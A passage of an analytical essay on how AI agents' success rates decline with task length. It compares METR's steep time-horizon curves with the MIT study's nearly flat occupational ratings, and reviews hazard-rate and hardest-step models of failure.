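In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss argues for a much flatter curve because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. On this view, METR's horizons describe a task of typical difficulty for its length. An employer will also have unusually hard and unusually easy one-hour tasks, and at 80% success the hard ones lower the average more than the easy ones raise it. Moss therefore applies a tenfold correction to the 80% horizons. This objection would be decisive if METR had fitted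 its curve only to typical tasks, but METR fits it to the passes and failures on all the tasks, so the variation should already have flattened it. Nguyen and Fithian's most detailed model also explicitly allows for this variation and averages over it. For the strongest AIs, its curves nearly coincide with the ordinary ones, whereas a tenfold error at 80% would have produced a visible difference.

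At a slope of −1.9, a model with an eight-hour horizon succeeds 90% of the time on tasks of about half an hour and 10% of the time on tasks of about 115 hours. That slope is steep enough to separate routine tasks from tasks the model rarely completes, but most of what a programmer is likely to do in a week falls between the two.

### Whether the curve shifts or rotates

METR's predictions on hidden tasks improved as it pulled each model's slope closer to the average, and they were best when all the slopes were equal. Nguyen and Fithian also compared a shared slope with separate slopes, using 26 AIs. They hid about a fifth of the task families at a time and graded the predictions in 12 ways. The shared slope did better on 11 of them.

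Published horizons up to 2025 are consistent with this. METR's figures for the first version of GPT-4, a 50% horizon of about 4 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 37 seconds, imply a slope of about −1.7. The slopes of o3 and GPT-5, released about two years later, are slightly steeper. Opus 4.5, released at the end of 2025, has a slope of about −1.8. The 50% horizon grew more than seventyfold from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, with no sign that the slope steadily flattened.

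It is harder to say whether this continued in 2026. Opus 4.6's adjusted slope of −1.8 matches Opus 4.5's unadjusted one, but the same adjustment would also steepen the older models' curves. METR guesses that errors in human times generally lower 80% horizons by about a fifth. A slight flattening might therefore remain if every model's curve were corrected, but it would be much smaller than the drop from −1.8 to −1.2 in the first figures.

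The main difficulty is that Opus 4.6 fails too few tasks. To locate a model's curve, METR needs easy tasks that the model passes and hard ones that it fails, as Understanding AI explains, and Opus 4.6 passed some of the hardest available. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the model's 50% horizon. Of the 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once and four reliably. Rein, commenting on the result for METR, wrote: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." An interval that wide is compatible with either a parallel shift or a substantial rotation of the curve.

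Some forecasters do see a rotation. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares each model's success curve with a curve for METR's human professionals, who also fail more often on longer tasks. It defines a model's horizon as the longest task on which the model is more reliable than the professionals. By this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, while the ordinary 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

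The faster growth depends heavily on the slopes of the success curves. Two curves cross only if one is steeper, and as their slopes become equal, the crossing point can move toward infinity even if neither curve has changed much. In the discussion around *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a defender of the measure says that AI slopes had essentially caught up with the human slope by Claude 4.5, but concedes that the trend in slopes is noisy. The trend was statistically significant for OpenAI's models, but across all companies it became significant only when Opus 4.5 was added.

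The human curve is also a doubtful benchmark because its slope depends on the failed attempts that METR leaves out of its task times. If people give up on long tasks out of boredom, the model will appear to overtake them at a length where a motivated professional would still do better. The better predictions from a shared slope seem to me stronger evidence than one late data point in a noisy trend.

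### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

All of these slopes come from straight-line fits. Nguyen and Fithian found the flat stretch by instead fitting a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, and requiring only that difficulty never fall as tasks take humans longer. Every AI shares the same spline, so it describes the tasks rather than any particular model. A second version also estimates a separate difficulty for each task, based on which AIs passed it.

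Both versions predicted hidden results better than the straight line on all 12 measures. The improvement comes largely from six AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 period. Their observed success rates level off across the flat stretch, where a straight line keeps falling.

The success rates of models like these were nearly flat, at around 50%, on tasks that take human experts 3 to 30 minutes. A tiny improvement could therefore raise the task length at which a model succeeds half the time from 3 minutes to 30. Within that range, progress looked like a small rising tide, with all the tasks gaining together. Beyond it, longer tasks gained later.

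The flat stretch distorts METR's published trend less than one might expect. METR fits a straight line to all 228 tasks, which smooths over the flat stretch. Its horizons therefore track Nguyen and Fithian's ability estimates closely, even where they misplace the task length at which a model actually succeeds half the time. The spline locates that length more accurately, but it exaggerates the progress of any model that is just crossing the flat stretch. The choice between the two fits hardly matters for the most recent models, because their horizons are well above 30 minutes.

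Nobody knows whether other flat stretches exist at longer task lengths. Nguyen and Fithian point out that tasks longer than 30 hours may not follow the same pattern as shorter ones. Part of the reported progress to week-long tasks could therefore be as easy as the step from 3 to 30 minutes, or much harder than the previous doublings.

### Success at fixed task lengths

The most direct way to see which tasks AIs got better at is to choose a few task lengths and follow each one over time. Nguyen and Fithian do this for seven lengths between 15 seconds and 16 hours, plotting the log-odds of success against the AIs' release dates. Under a rising tide, the seven lines would be close together and rise side by side. In a crashing wave, they would be far apart, and AIs would go from rarely succeeding to almost always succeeding at a different date for each length. If progress were frontier-only,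 the lines for long tasks would rise while the lines for short tasks stayed above them and almost level.

The lines in the plot are well separated, except those for 4-minute and 15-minute tasks, which run close together. This pattern matches frontier-only progress overall, with a small rising-tide effect across those two task lengths.

The plot is less informative about rotation because it shows probabilities from the fitted curves, and the fit gives every AI the same slope. In the straight-line version, the lines therefore had to be parallel, and a model that had improved only on long tasks would still appear to have improved on short ones. The evidence against frontier-only progress has to come from the predictions on hidden tasks, which were no better when each AI had its own slope.

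The next table shows a similar calculation for four models, using a slope of −1.9 and 50% horizons of 4 minutes, 1 hour, 293 minutes and 40 hours. The last row is the most speculative because it depends on the assumptions that "about a working week" means 40 hours and that the slope is unchanged on the new tasks.

| Model | 1 minute | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
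| GPT-4 (2023) | 76% | 25% | 10% | 3% | 1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) | 97% | 76% | 50% | 24% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | 99% | 92% | 79% | 54% | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | over 99% | 99% | 95% | 87% | 68% |

Between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, success rates rose most on 15-minute tasks, by about 51 percentage points. From there to Opus 4.5, the largest gains were on tasks of one to four hours, and in the final step they were on 16-hour tasks. The largest gains thus moved to longer tasks, but each step raised success noticeably at several lengths. Success on four-hour tasks rose from 3% to 24% to 54% to 87%, which would have given programmers much more warning than a single sudden jump.

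The calculated figures for very short tasks are probably too high, since models still sometimes fail tasks that ought to be trivial. The flat stretch also means the 15-minute column should be closer to the results for two- or three-minute tasks.

With a slope of −1.9 and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the log-odds of success rise by about 1.9 a year. A task then goes from 10% to 90% success in 2.3 years, compared with about four and a half years at the original seven-month doubling time. Tasks that models pass half the time would reach about 87% a year later.

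Success rates on individual tasks can change far more abruptly than these averages. METR lists the six public tasks that Opus 4.5 sometimes or always failed, along with the results for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. Four of the tasks were RE-Bench problems, on which the success rates rose from 0% to 100%, from 25% to 100%, from 25% to 86% and from 50% to 100%. On a fifth task, which involved finding a mathematical formula to fit some data, the rate rose from 0% to 83%. On the sixth, it remained at 0%.

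These tasks suit Opus 4.6 unusually well because the RE-Bench problems ask for a measurable quantity to be improved as far as possible. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. The tasks are also a small, selected group, and a model often passes or fails the same task on nearly every attempt, which makes jumps more likely. Still, they show how a fairly gradual rise in the average can conceal sharp changes on individual tasks. Someone whose work was mainly one such task would have gone from no useful help to dependable automation in a single release, while the average across all long tasks rose more gradually.

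### Benchmarks outside METR's collection

In July 2025, Kwa and Vincent Cheng of METR applied the same method to nine benchmarks from several fields. The time people needed for a task predicted its difficulty for AI well in programming contests and mathematics, but hardly at all in questions about videos. People take longer to answer a question about a long video because there is more to watch, but the answer may be no harder to find for an AI that can process the whole recording. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR took this result as a sign that the time horizon was not a sound measure for video questions.

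METR found similar exponential trends in time horizons across fields, but the horizons themselves differed widely at any given date. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. AI could therefore be improving rapidly on hour-long programming tasks while still failing almost all tasks of the same length in another field, so a single horizon for AI would not describe either field.

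A critic of the METR plot, writing at Transformer, argues that the agreement between fields is not independent support for it. The critic says that many of the human times in the other benchmarks are guesses by the people who labelled the tasks, that the tasks are no more realistic than METR's, and that AI companies train their models aggressively for all of them. The point about training is a serious objection to the trends, because if companies train for every well-known benchmark, scores could rise together without similar progress on ordinary work. It is a weaker objection to the contrast in slopes, because training for all the benchmarks wouldn't explain why human time predicts difficulty in mathematics but not in video questions. Guessed times might explain some of that contrast, since random errors in the times flatten the curve.

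### How much errors in the human times matter

The human times are the weakest part of METR's data. METR acknowledges that different conventions for timing people could change horizons by more than a factor of 1.25. For example, the best engineers at AI companies would finish faster than the professionals METR hired, so using the engineers' times would shorten every horizon.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data treating the human times as uncertain, to account for tasks that few people had attempted, estimated times and failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves changed much more. Including failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, because a task that some people fail is harder than the successful times suggest. A systematic error as large as the typical difference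 between two people's times raised or lowered the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

If every task really takes 2.3 times as long as METR estimates, every horizon is also 2.3 times as long. The ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's stays the same, and so does the doubling time. The curve's slope doesn't change either, because on a logarithmic scale the whole curve shifts along the axis. A claim that a model has a twelve-hour horizon is therefore much less reliable than a claim that horizons double every few months.

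An error that grows with task length would be more damaging. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's stronger professionals tended to take the harder tasks. Suppose the people who did ten-hour tasks worked twice as fast as those who did one-minute tasks. At the slower group's speed, the long tasks would take twenty hours, making them 1,200 times as long as the short ones instead of 600 times. This wider range would shorten the doubling time by about 10% and make the slope about 10% flatter.

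The yearly gain in log-odds on a given task would not change, because an AI's chance of passing doesn't depend on the human time METR assigned to the task. But a larger bias of this kind would mean the wave is broader than it now appears, with more tasks improving at once. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

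## Evidence from workers' ratings of AI output across occupations

METR's tasks come mostly from software, and a program can score most of them. A lesson plan or a staff schedule has no automatic test, so evidence about ordinary office work has to come largely from people who do that work. Mertens and colleagues asked workers to rate AI answers to tasks from their own occupations. Their July 2026 results use 60,845 ratings and replace an earlier version with about 17,000.

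The success curve is almost flat, with the chance of a usable answer falling by only about 6.6 percentage points when a task takes a person ten times as long. Newer models have raised that chance by similar amounts on short and long tasks, so progress on this test has been a rising tide.

### Turning job descriptions into test questions

The tasks come from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of what people do at work. Each entry in its *Task Statements* attaches one short description to one occupation, for example "Prepare checks that itemize and total meal costs and sales taxes." The release that Mertens and colleagues used has 18,786 entries. Many describe physical work, so the researchers had GPT-4 estimate how much time a text-only chatbot would save on each one. They kept the 11,768 tasks (63%) with an estimated saving of more than 10%. That threshold is low compared with the 50%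 that Eloundou and colleagues required in an earlier study of which jobs AI might affect, and it lets in many tasks in which writing is only part of the work.

A one-line task description is too vague to answer, so GPT-5 wrote six concrete examples of each task. Each example describes a single realistic situation in about 150 words, at a difficulty suited to an experienced worker. GPT-5 also screened the examples and rejected those that covered too little of the original task, needed something other than a written answer, or left out necessary information. The researchers dropped 232 tasks that never yielded enough valid examples. The July results cover 12,078 examples from 6,648 of the remaining 11,536 tasks.

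Answers came from 41 models, ranging from Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Each model received the same instructions, which gave it an occupation and an example and asked for no more than 700 words, for five-minute and week-long tasks alike. The models answered a single prompt without tools, so they could not look anything up, open a file or run a calculation in a program, and they received no comments to use in a second draft.

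The newest model in the MIT study dates from August 2025. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranks models on tasks from 44 occupations and lets them browse the web and run commands. Its top 15 entries all date from July to November 2026. It scores models by comparing their work with each other's, so it doesn't measure what share of the work a manager would accept. But none of today's leading systems is in the MIT data, and testers now routinely give models tools that the MIT models lacked.

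Mertens and colleagues recruited raters through Prolific, a website where researchers find people for surveys. Raters had to live in the United States and have at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each rater chose a task from that occupation and checked whether the example of it was clear, realistic and representative. If it wasn't, the rater was given another. The rater then rated answers from five models, without knowing that AI had written them, and estimated how long the task would take a person. The median estimate was 2.75 hours, and four fifths of the estimates were between half an hour and 25 hours.

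The researchers discarded and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected because some people had failed attention checks, given nearly every answer the same score, or reported implausible task times. Any random clicking that remained would flatten the success curve. However, the slope was nearly the same for people who passed all four attention checks (−0.267) as for those who failed one (−0.272). If carelessness were responsible for the flat curve, the first group's curve should have been noticeably steeper.

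Almost every answer has only one rating. The 12,078 examples have five answers each, which makes 60,390 answers for 60,845 ratings. The study therefore can't show how often two experienced workers would have disagreed about the same answer. Averages over thousands of ratings can still be precise, but a single rating may reflect one person's taste.

### What counts as usable without edits

Workers scored each answer from 1 to 9 based on how a manager would probably see it. Answers scored 1 to 3 aren't useful and need rework, with a 1 requiring a start from scratch. Answers scored 4 to 6 are useful after editing, with major edits needed at 4 and minor ones at 6. Answers scored 7 or higher need no edits.

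Mertens and colleagues count a score of 7 or more as success because they want to measure automation. An answer that scores 6 may save a worker hours but still has to be finished, whereas one that scores 7 can be used without further edits. The standard for quality is still low, since a 7 means only "minimally sufficient".

| Score | Meaning | Share of answers with this score or higher |
|---|---|---|
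| 4 | Useful after major edits | at least 90% |
| 7 | Minimally sufficient without edits | 60% |
| 8 | Average quality without edits | 49.7% |
| 9 | Superior quality without edits | 27% |

One of the study's five-minute examples shows that even a small mistake can make an answer unusable. A restaurant's ordering system has failed, so someone has to write three checks by hand for a table of five. Food is taxed at 8% and alcohol at 10%. It is 5:45 p.m., and appetizers are half price until 6. The manager has waived the charge for the nachos, one guest has a $15 gift card, and the first and third checks share a $12 plate of calamari.

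At half price the calamari costs $6, so the two checks that split it should each include $3. One model put $6 on both because it halved the price only once, instead of once for the discount and again for the split. It got everything else right, including the two tax rates and the gift card, but the first check came to $63.08 instead of $59.84, and the third to $13.08 instead of $9.84. The worker noted that the answer contained factual errors. Another model got all three checks right.

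Other answers omit necessary information. In another example, the task was to schedule weekend shifts at a hotel, with at most 760 working hours in total and 12 hours' rest between shifts. One model listed some shifts and wrote that they complied with the rules, but didn't show the total hours or who would work when, so a manager would have to redo most of the schedule. The better answer named the workers and correctly totaled their hours at 514, and a manager could use it as written.

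At least 90% of answers scored 4 or more and 60% scored 7 or more, so at least three quarters of the failures were answers that a worker could have rescued by editing. Counting only the answers that pass therefore leaves out much of the help that falls short of automation. It also leaves out the time it takes to find out which answers pass. For example, somebody has to read the calamari checks closely to notice the mistake.

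### How much the success rates mean

The 60% is an average over models of very different ages and sizes. Thompson (2026), in *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI*, puts the figure for the most capable models at about two thirds. Workers saw only one answer from each model per example, so the ratings can't show whether a model would succeed at the same tasks every time. Firms still have to pay people to review the output, and Thompson argues that getting from "usually right" to "reliably right" is often the most expensive step.

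The closest comparison is GDPval, a test that OpenAI built from tasks in 44 occupations. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reports blind tests on 220 of those tasks. Judges rated the output of Claude Opus 4.1, the best performer, as good as or better than a human expert's 47.6% of the time. In the MIT study, the regression for scores of 8 or more implies that large models released in 2025 reached average quality about 56% of the time on a task of median length. The MIT workers had to imagine an average colleague, which is probably an easier standard than an expert's work. The two results are close enough to broadly agree, but the gap between them is a reason not to rely on the exact percentages.

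There are better reasons not to read 60% as the share of office work that AI could take over. Mertens told Murray that the success rates don't imply that "a corresponding share of tasks can or should be automated today." Every example included all the information needed for a good answer, whereas a real hotel manager would first have to find out who had called in sick and when the linen was coming. The sample probably also overrepresents occupations whose workers are easy to recruit online, and Mertens and colleagues suspect that other occupations are harder to automate.

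Whether firms use AI for a task also depends on cost. In an earlier study of about 1,000 tasks that computer vision might do, Thompson's group found that the tasks worth automating at the prices of the time accounted for only 23% of the total wages paid for these tasks. That figure doesn't carry over to language models, because a chatbot is much cheaper to start using than a custom vision system, but it does show that firms may not find it worthwhile to automate many tasks that AI can do.

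### A nearly flat success curve

Over all models and occupations, the slope is −0.27. The next table gives the success rates that the fitted curve predicts.

| Human time | Usable without edits |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 68% |
| 1 hour | 63% |
| 8 hours | 57% |
| 40 hours | 53% |

A task that takes a working week is 240 times as long as a ten-minute task, but its success rate is only 15 percentage points lower. At METR's slope of about −1.9, the same increase in length would reduce a model's success rate from 90% to below 10%.

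When Mertens and colleagues sorted the tasks into ten groups by length, the average success rate fell in almost a straight line, by only about 6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in length. Task length is far less useful for predicting single cases. By one common measure, knowing it improves the fit by only about half a percent over assuming the same success rate for every task. Other factors must mostly determine whether a worker accepts an answer, perhaps the subject, the details of the example or the person doing the rating.

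The time a task takes a person is therefore a poor measure of difficulty for this work, and it would be of very little help to a manager deciding which tasks to give one of these models.

The slope changed in several checks but stayed shallow. It was −0.25 after adjusting for the raters' backgrounds and for differences between models. Comparing tasks only within the same occupation flattened it to −0.17, so part of the small decline occurs because occupations with longer tasks tend to get lower ratings.

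The order in which workers saw the answers made a larger difference. Until February 2026 the survey showed the models in a fixed order, and the ratings from that period have a slope of −0.36. After the researchers began to shuffle the order, the slope was −0.24. About four fifths of the ratings come from the later period, and correcting the earlier ones for order changed the overall slope only from −0.269 to −0.263. Even the slope of −0.36 is less than a fifth of METR's.

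### Differences between occupations

An average slope could hide steep declines in some kinds of work, so Mertens and colleagues also fitted a separate curve to each job family, a group of related occupations. The steepest slope was −0.39, in personal care and service, where a tenfold increase in task length lowers a 60% success rate to about 50%. The researchers could not detect a slope in about half of the families.

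Success rates differ more visibly across occupations than slopes do. Legal work had the lowest rate, at 49.8%, while Murray reports more than 70% for installation, maintenance and repair. The repair figure covers only the written part of the job, such as explaining to a customer what went wrong, because the screening removed the repairs themselves. We can therefore infer little from it about how much of a mechanic's day AI could take over.

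The results for single families are also uncertain. In the earlier version of the study, personal care had a slope of −0.93, from 485 ratings. With more data, it became less than half as steep. A family can also have no detectable slope because too few people took the survey, not only because length makes no difference. Legal work had a slope of −0.04 in the earlier version, but the standard error was 0.32, so the true slope could easily have been as steep as the average or steeper.

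Computer and mathematical occupations are especially relevant to the comparison with METR. They had 1,955 ratings in the earlier version, more than any other family, and a slope of −0.25, about the same as for all occupations together. Something about how the two groups set and score their tasks is therefore more likely to explain the flat MIT curve than the mix of occupations. If the curve were flat only because the study includes restaurants and hotels, the curve for computing tasks should have been much steeper.

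Mertens and colleagues also compared older and newer models by job family, using only tasks that both had attempted, because a curve plotted against the time tasks take humans can't show whether some kinds of work gained more than others. Performance improved by similar amounts in most families, though some gained noticeably more than others. Progress has therefore been spread across different kinds of work as well as tasks of different lengths.

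### Newer models and larger models

AI companies can improve their models by making them larger or by changing how they build and train them. The 41 models vary enough in size and age to compare the two approaches. Mertens and colleagues first split the models by release date, at the start of 2025, and then by size, at 100 billion parameters. The table shows the success rates that their regressions imply.

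| Human time | Older → newer models | Smaller → larger models |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 63% → 71% | 63% → 73% |
| 1 hour | 58% → 66% | 59% → 67% |
| 8 hours | 52% → 61% | 54% → 61% |
| 40 hours | 47% → 56% | 50% → 55% |

The slope is −0.28 for older models and −0.27 for newer ones, so the curve has shifted up in parallel. The newer models lead by 8 or 9 points at every task length.

Model size, by contrast, rotates the curve. The slope is −0.23 for smaller models and −0.32 for larger ones, so the larger models' lead shrinks from almost 10 points on ten-minute tasks to less than 6 on week-long ones. Larger models are still ahead at every task length in the study, and the fitted lines, if extended, would not cross until tasks took a person several years.

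Mertens and colleagues suggest that long tasks are harder to improve on. A long task may consist of short tasks that depend on each other, and a model might need extra training to combine them. A larger model would then do each short task better without being correspondingly better at combining them. The comparison by release date fits this explanation, because newer models gained as much on long tasks as on short ones. They presumably benefit from something other than size, most likely their training. The researchers did not test this directly. They also mention another possible explanation, that companies release small and large models on different schedules and with different patterns of performance.

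The comparisons by model age and size overlap, because 14 of the 25 newer models are large, compared with 6 of the 16 older ones. Some of the newer models' apparent advantage therefore comes from their size. When Mertens and colleagues estimated both effects together, the newer models' advantage on very short tasks fell from 0.36 to 0.25 log-odds, while the rotation with size stayed about the same. In this joint estimate, newer models gained slightly more on long tasks than on short ones, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

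The split between large and small models at 100 billion parameters is also inexact, because several companies don't disclose their models' sizes and the researchers had to classify some models by judgment. A few errors would probably blur the contrast between the two groups more than create it, which makes the rotation somewhat more believable.

Short tasks gained at least as much as long tasks from larger model size, and nearly as much from a later release date, so neither comparison looks like frontier-only progress. If anything, a company that relied on size alone would make its models more reliable on short tasks first.

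### How quickly the tide has risen

To measure the pace of progress, Mertens and colleagues used only the leading models in each quarter. They began with Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 and Qwen 2 72B in the second quarter of 2024 and ended with a group that included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in the third quarter of 2025. Some of the models were arguably not leading, such as GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model included in late 2024, but a stricter selection gave qualitatively similar results.

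Over those five quarters, the success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from 60% to just over 70%. The same equation gives a rise from 69% to 79% on five-minute tasks and from 51% to 63% on 24-hour tasks. The long tasks gained slightly more in percentage points because their success rates were closer to 50%.

The researchers also express the pace as the time the failure rate takes to halve, which was 2.2 to 2.8 years depending on task length. They calculated this from the change in the failure rate between December 2024 and December 2025, assuming a constant pace. On five-minute tasks, the equation gives a fall from about 26% to 19% over that year, which would be a modest saving for an office that has to redo failed answers.

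This halving time isn't constant. In the logistic model it is roughly

halving time = 0.693/(δ·p)

where p is the current success rate and δ is again 0.411 a year. Failures become rarer more quickly, in proportion, when success is already high. That is why short tasks are at the 2.2-year end of the range and long ones at the 2.8-year end. Even as success approaches 100%, the halving time can't fall below about 1.7 years unless δ rises, and the study's projections to 2030 accordingly have near-perfect work arriving years after merely good work.

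The third measure, a doubling time of 2.7 months for the time horizon, makes the same progress sound far faster. Using the July estimates, the leading models' 50% horizon would have grown from about 30 hours in the second quarter of 2024 to about 1,400 hours in the third quarter of 2025, which is most of a working year and far longer than almost any task in the study. Over the same period, the success rate on any given task rose by 10 to 13 points.

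Because a flat curve inflates the horizon, Mertens and colleagues prefer success rates and failure rates. When only superior work (a score of 8 or 9) counts as a success, the doubling time gets shorter but the failure rate halves more slowly. The curves are slightly flatter, which makes the horizon double faster, and success rates are lower, which slows the proportional fall in failures. Judging by doubling times alone, one would conclude that AI was improving fastest at superior work, even though an employer who needed such work would wait longer for the failures to go away.

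The horizon is also very sensitive to small changes in the data. The earlier version of the study put the 50% horizon for the second quarter of 2024 at about three hours, while the July estimates imply about 30 hours for the same quarter. The estimated success rate on three-hour tasks rose only from 50% to about 58% between the two versions. This small change moved the horizon so far because the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer.

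## Why success falls steeply with task length in some tests and barely in others

A tenfold increase in the time a task takes a human lowers the log-odds of AI success by about 1.9 on METR's software tasks, but by only 0.27 on the MIT study's office tasks. Both groups fitted the same kind of curve and tested some of the same AI models, so the sevenfold difference must come from the tasks or from how the researchers measured them. METR's curve would be a poor guide to ordinary jobs if strict scoring alone made it steep. If bad time estimates alone made the MIT curve flat, there could be a crashing wave in office work that the ratings don't show.

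### A constant chance of a fatal error

A long task gives an AI more chances to go wrong. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argued in a 2023 debate that this is especially damaging for language models, because each new piece of text builds on what the model has already written. If every piece has some chance of making the answer wrong, the chance of a correct answer shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. Mertens and colleagues cite this argument as a source of the crashing-wave view.

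Suppose an AI has a 1% chance at each step of making an error it can't recover from. It will complete a 10-step task 90% of the time, a 69-step task 50% of the time and a 500-step task less than 1% of the time. Halving the risk to 0.5% raises its reliability per step only from 99% to 99.5%, but doubles the length of task it completes half the time, to 138 steps.

The philosopher Toby Ord applied this reasoning to METR's results in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Ord assumed that the number of steps grows in proportion to human time, so that each extra minute of human time adds the same risk. Statisticians call the risk of failing at the next moment, for an attempt that hasn't failed yet, the hazard rate. If the hazard rate is constant, the 50% horizon is a half-life:

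chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

If task length is measured by how long a human takes, an AI with a 50% horizon of one hour would succeed at 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks.

This equation has no adjustable slope, so it implies that the 80% horizon should be about a third as long as the 50% horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports 80% horizons only a sixth to a quarter as long as the 50% ones, so the real curves are flatter. Near the 50% mark, a constant hazard rate implies a slope of about −3.2, much steeper than METR's −1.9.

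Part of the reason is probably that many errors don't make the whole task fail. Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed attempts and found that models had become much better at adapting to their mistakes instead of repeating unsuccessful actions.

Hamilton (2026) objected that a two-day task probably differs in kind from a two-hour one, and fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, whose hazard rate can rise or fall as a task goes on. The best fit for every AI had a falling hazard rate. Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and gave up the constant rate. The Weibull's shape parameter is 1 when the hazard rate is constant and below 1 when it falls. The AIs' values clustered around 0.6, and the value for METR's human professionals was about 0.37.

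The choice between curves matters most at high reliability. According to Ord, the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's logistic curve, and the data don't show which curve is right.

### One very hard step

Long tasks may also be harder because they are more likely to contain a step that the AI cannot do. Jacob Hilton develops this idea in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, named after a statistical method for rating players from the results of their games.

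In Hilton's account, every task draws a set of random numbers that represent the difficulty of its steps, and a longer task draws more of them. The AI also draws random numbers, and a more capable AI draws more. The AI succeeds if its highest number beats the task's highest. Since every number in the combined set is equally likely to be the highest, the chance of success is the AI's share of all the draws. If the task's draws grow in proportion to human time, then

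chance of success = h/(h + t)

This is exactly a logistic curve with a slope of −2.3. The next table gives the two accounts' predictions for an AI with a one-hour horizon, alongside a curve with METR's slope.

| Account | 1 minute | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk per step | 99% | 84% | 50% | 6% | 0.1% |
| One very hard step | 98% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 9% |
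| Slope of −1.9 | 97% | 76% | 50% | 24% | 13% |

The hardest-step account fits the results much more closely on long tasks. Hilton ran METR's original code and found slopes between about −1.6 and −2.6 for 14 AI models, averaging about −2.0. Most were slightly flatter than −2.3, which Hilton attributes to errors in the human times.

Hilton accepts that assuming a constant risk of fatal error leaves out an AI's ability to recover from small mistakes, and that the hardest-step account leaves out failures on easier steps. Ord replied that it would be more natural to imagine a gauntlet, in which the AI has to pass every step and some steps are much harder than others. Constant risk would then be the extreme case where all the steps are equally hard, and Hilton's hardest-step account would be the opposite extreme, where a single step determines the outcome.

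Neither account predicts a slope close to the MIT one. If office work followed Hilton's rule, an AI that succeeded at half of one-hour tasks would succeed at only about 2% of week-long ones.

### Steps that depend on one another

Mertens and colleagues offer an explanation that allows for both steep and flat curves. In their account, a task requires a chain of critical actions, each of which depends on the earlier ones. The AI succeeds if it can get to the end of the chain before its first fatal mistake. The length of the chain grows with human time raised to a power, γ. How far the AI can get varies, with a spread of σ on the log10 scale. Success then follows a logistic curve with

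slope = −γ/σ

The curve is steeper when work becomes more tightly coupled as tasks get longer. Suppose that γ is 1 in software, so a task ten times as long has ten times as many critical actions. If σ were the same in both studies, the MIT slope would imply a γ of about 0.14, so an office task ten times as long would have only about 1.4 times as many critical actions.

Success plausibly falls less steeply with task length in a lot of office work than in programming. A week-long plan may have a dozen sections, and a weak section on measuring results needn't spoil the one on recruitment. In a program, one wrong function can break everything that uses it.

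However, the slope gives only the ratio of γ to σ. The MIT slope could also mean that office work is as tightly coupled as software and that σ is seven times as large. σ includes everything else that affects a rating, such as the rater's taste, as well as variation in how many actions an AI can sustain. If it reflected only that variation, the number of actions would differ by an absurd factor of about 10^16 between the AI's worse and better attempts. Nobody has counted the dependent steps in either set of tasks, so for now the account describes the difference between the slopes but doesn't establish its cause.

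### Repeated attempts at the same task

METR had AIs attempt the same tasks repeatedly, which provides a test of the constant-risk and hardest-step accounts. If an AI's chance of success depended only on a task's length, its results on tasks near its 50% horizon would vary like coin flips, and six attempts at one such task would all match only about 3% of the time. Matching results would be common on very easy and very hard tasks. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that overall, about 60% of the sets of attempts should be all successes or all failures, but 83% actually are.

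This rules out the simplest constant-risk account, in which an AI is equally likely to fail any task of a given length. Something about a task besides its length must make an AI pass or fail it repeatedly.

A single very hard step would make repeated attempts at a task tend to agree, because every attempt includes that step. Hilton's description doesn't specify whether the AI's own numbers change between attempts. If they don't, every set of attempts would be unanimous, which is too much agreement. If the AI draws new numbers each time, it would get six matching results about 29% of the time at its 50% horizon. Across the whole collection, the unanimous share would then be a little over 70%, according to a rough calculation with tasks spaced evenly over the range of lengths. That is still below 83%, but closer to it than the 60% for independent attempts is.

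However, the agreement doesn't rule out a constant risk within each task. An AI might have a constant 0.1% risk of failure per step on one task and a constant 10% risk on another of the same length. It would then pass the first nearly every time and fail the second nearly every time.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, found a way to test this version too. If the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, an AI is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at a two-hour version of it, so requiring two successes in two attempts should halve the 50% horizon. If the AI instead always succeeded or always failed at a given task, the second success would be certain after the first and the horizon wouldn't shrink.

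For the five strongest AIs in METR's older collection, Zhao's estimates imply that the horizon shrinks by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.4. Merlet Echavarría found that requiring four successes in four attempts shortens the horizon by a factor of about 2.4 on average, whereas a constant risk would shorten it by a factor of four. AIs therefore repeat their own results even more than they would if risks were unequal but constant.

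Zhao takes this as evidence that the risk neither stays constant nor declines within a task for those five AIs, contrary to what Ord concluded from Hamilton's curves. The evidence is weaker in METR's newer collection. When Zhao uses only the tasks that people completed under timed conditions, the results for the ten strongest AIs are all compatible with a constant risk.

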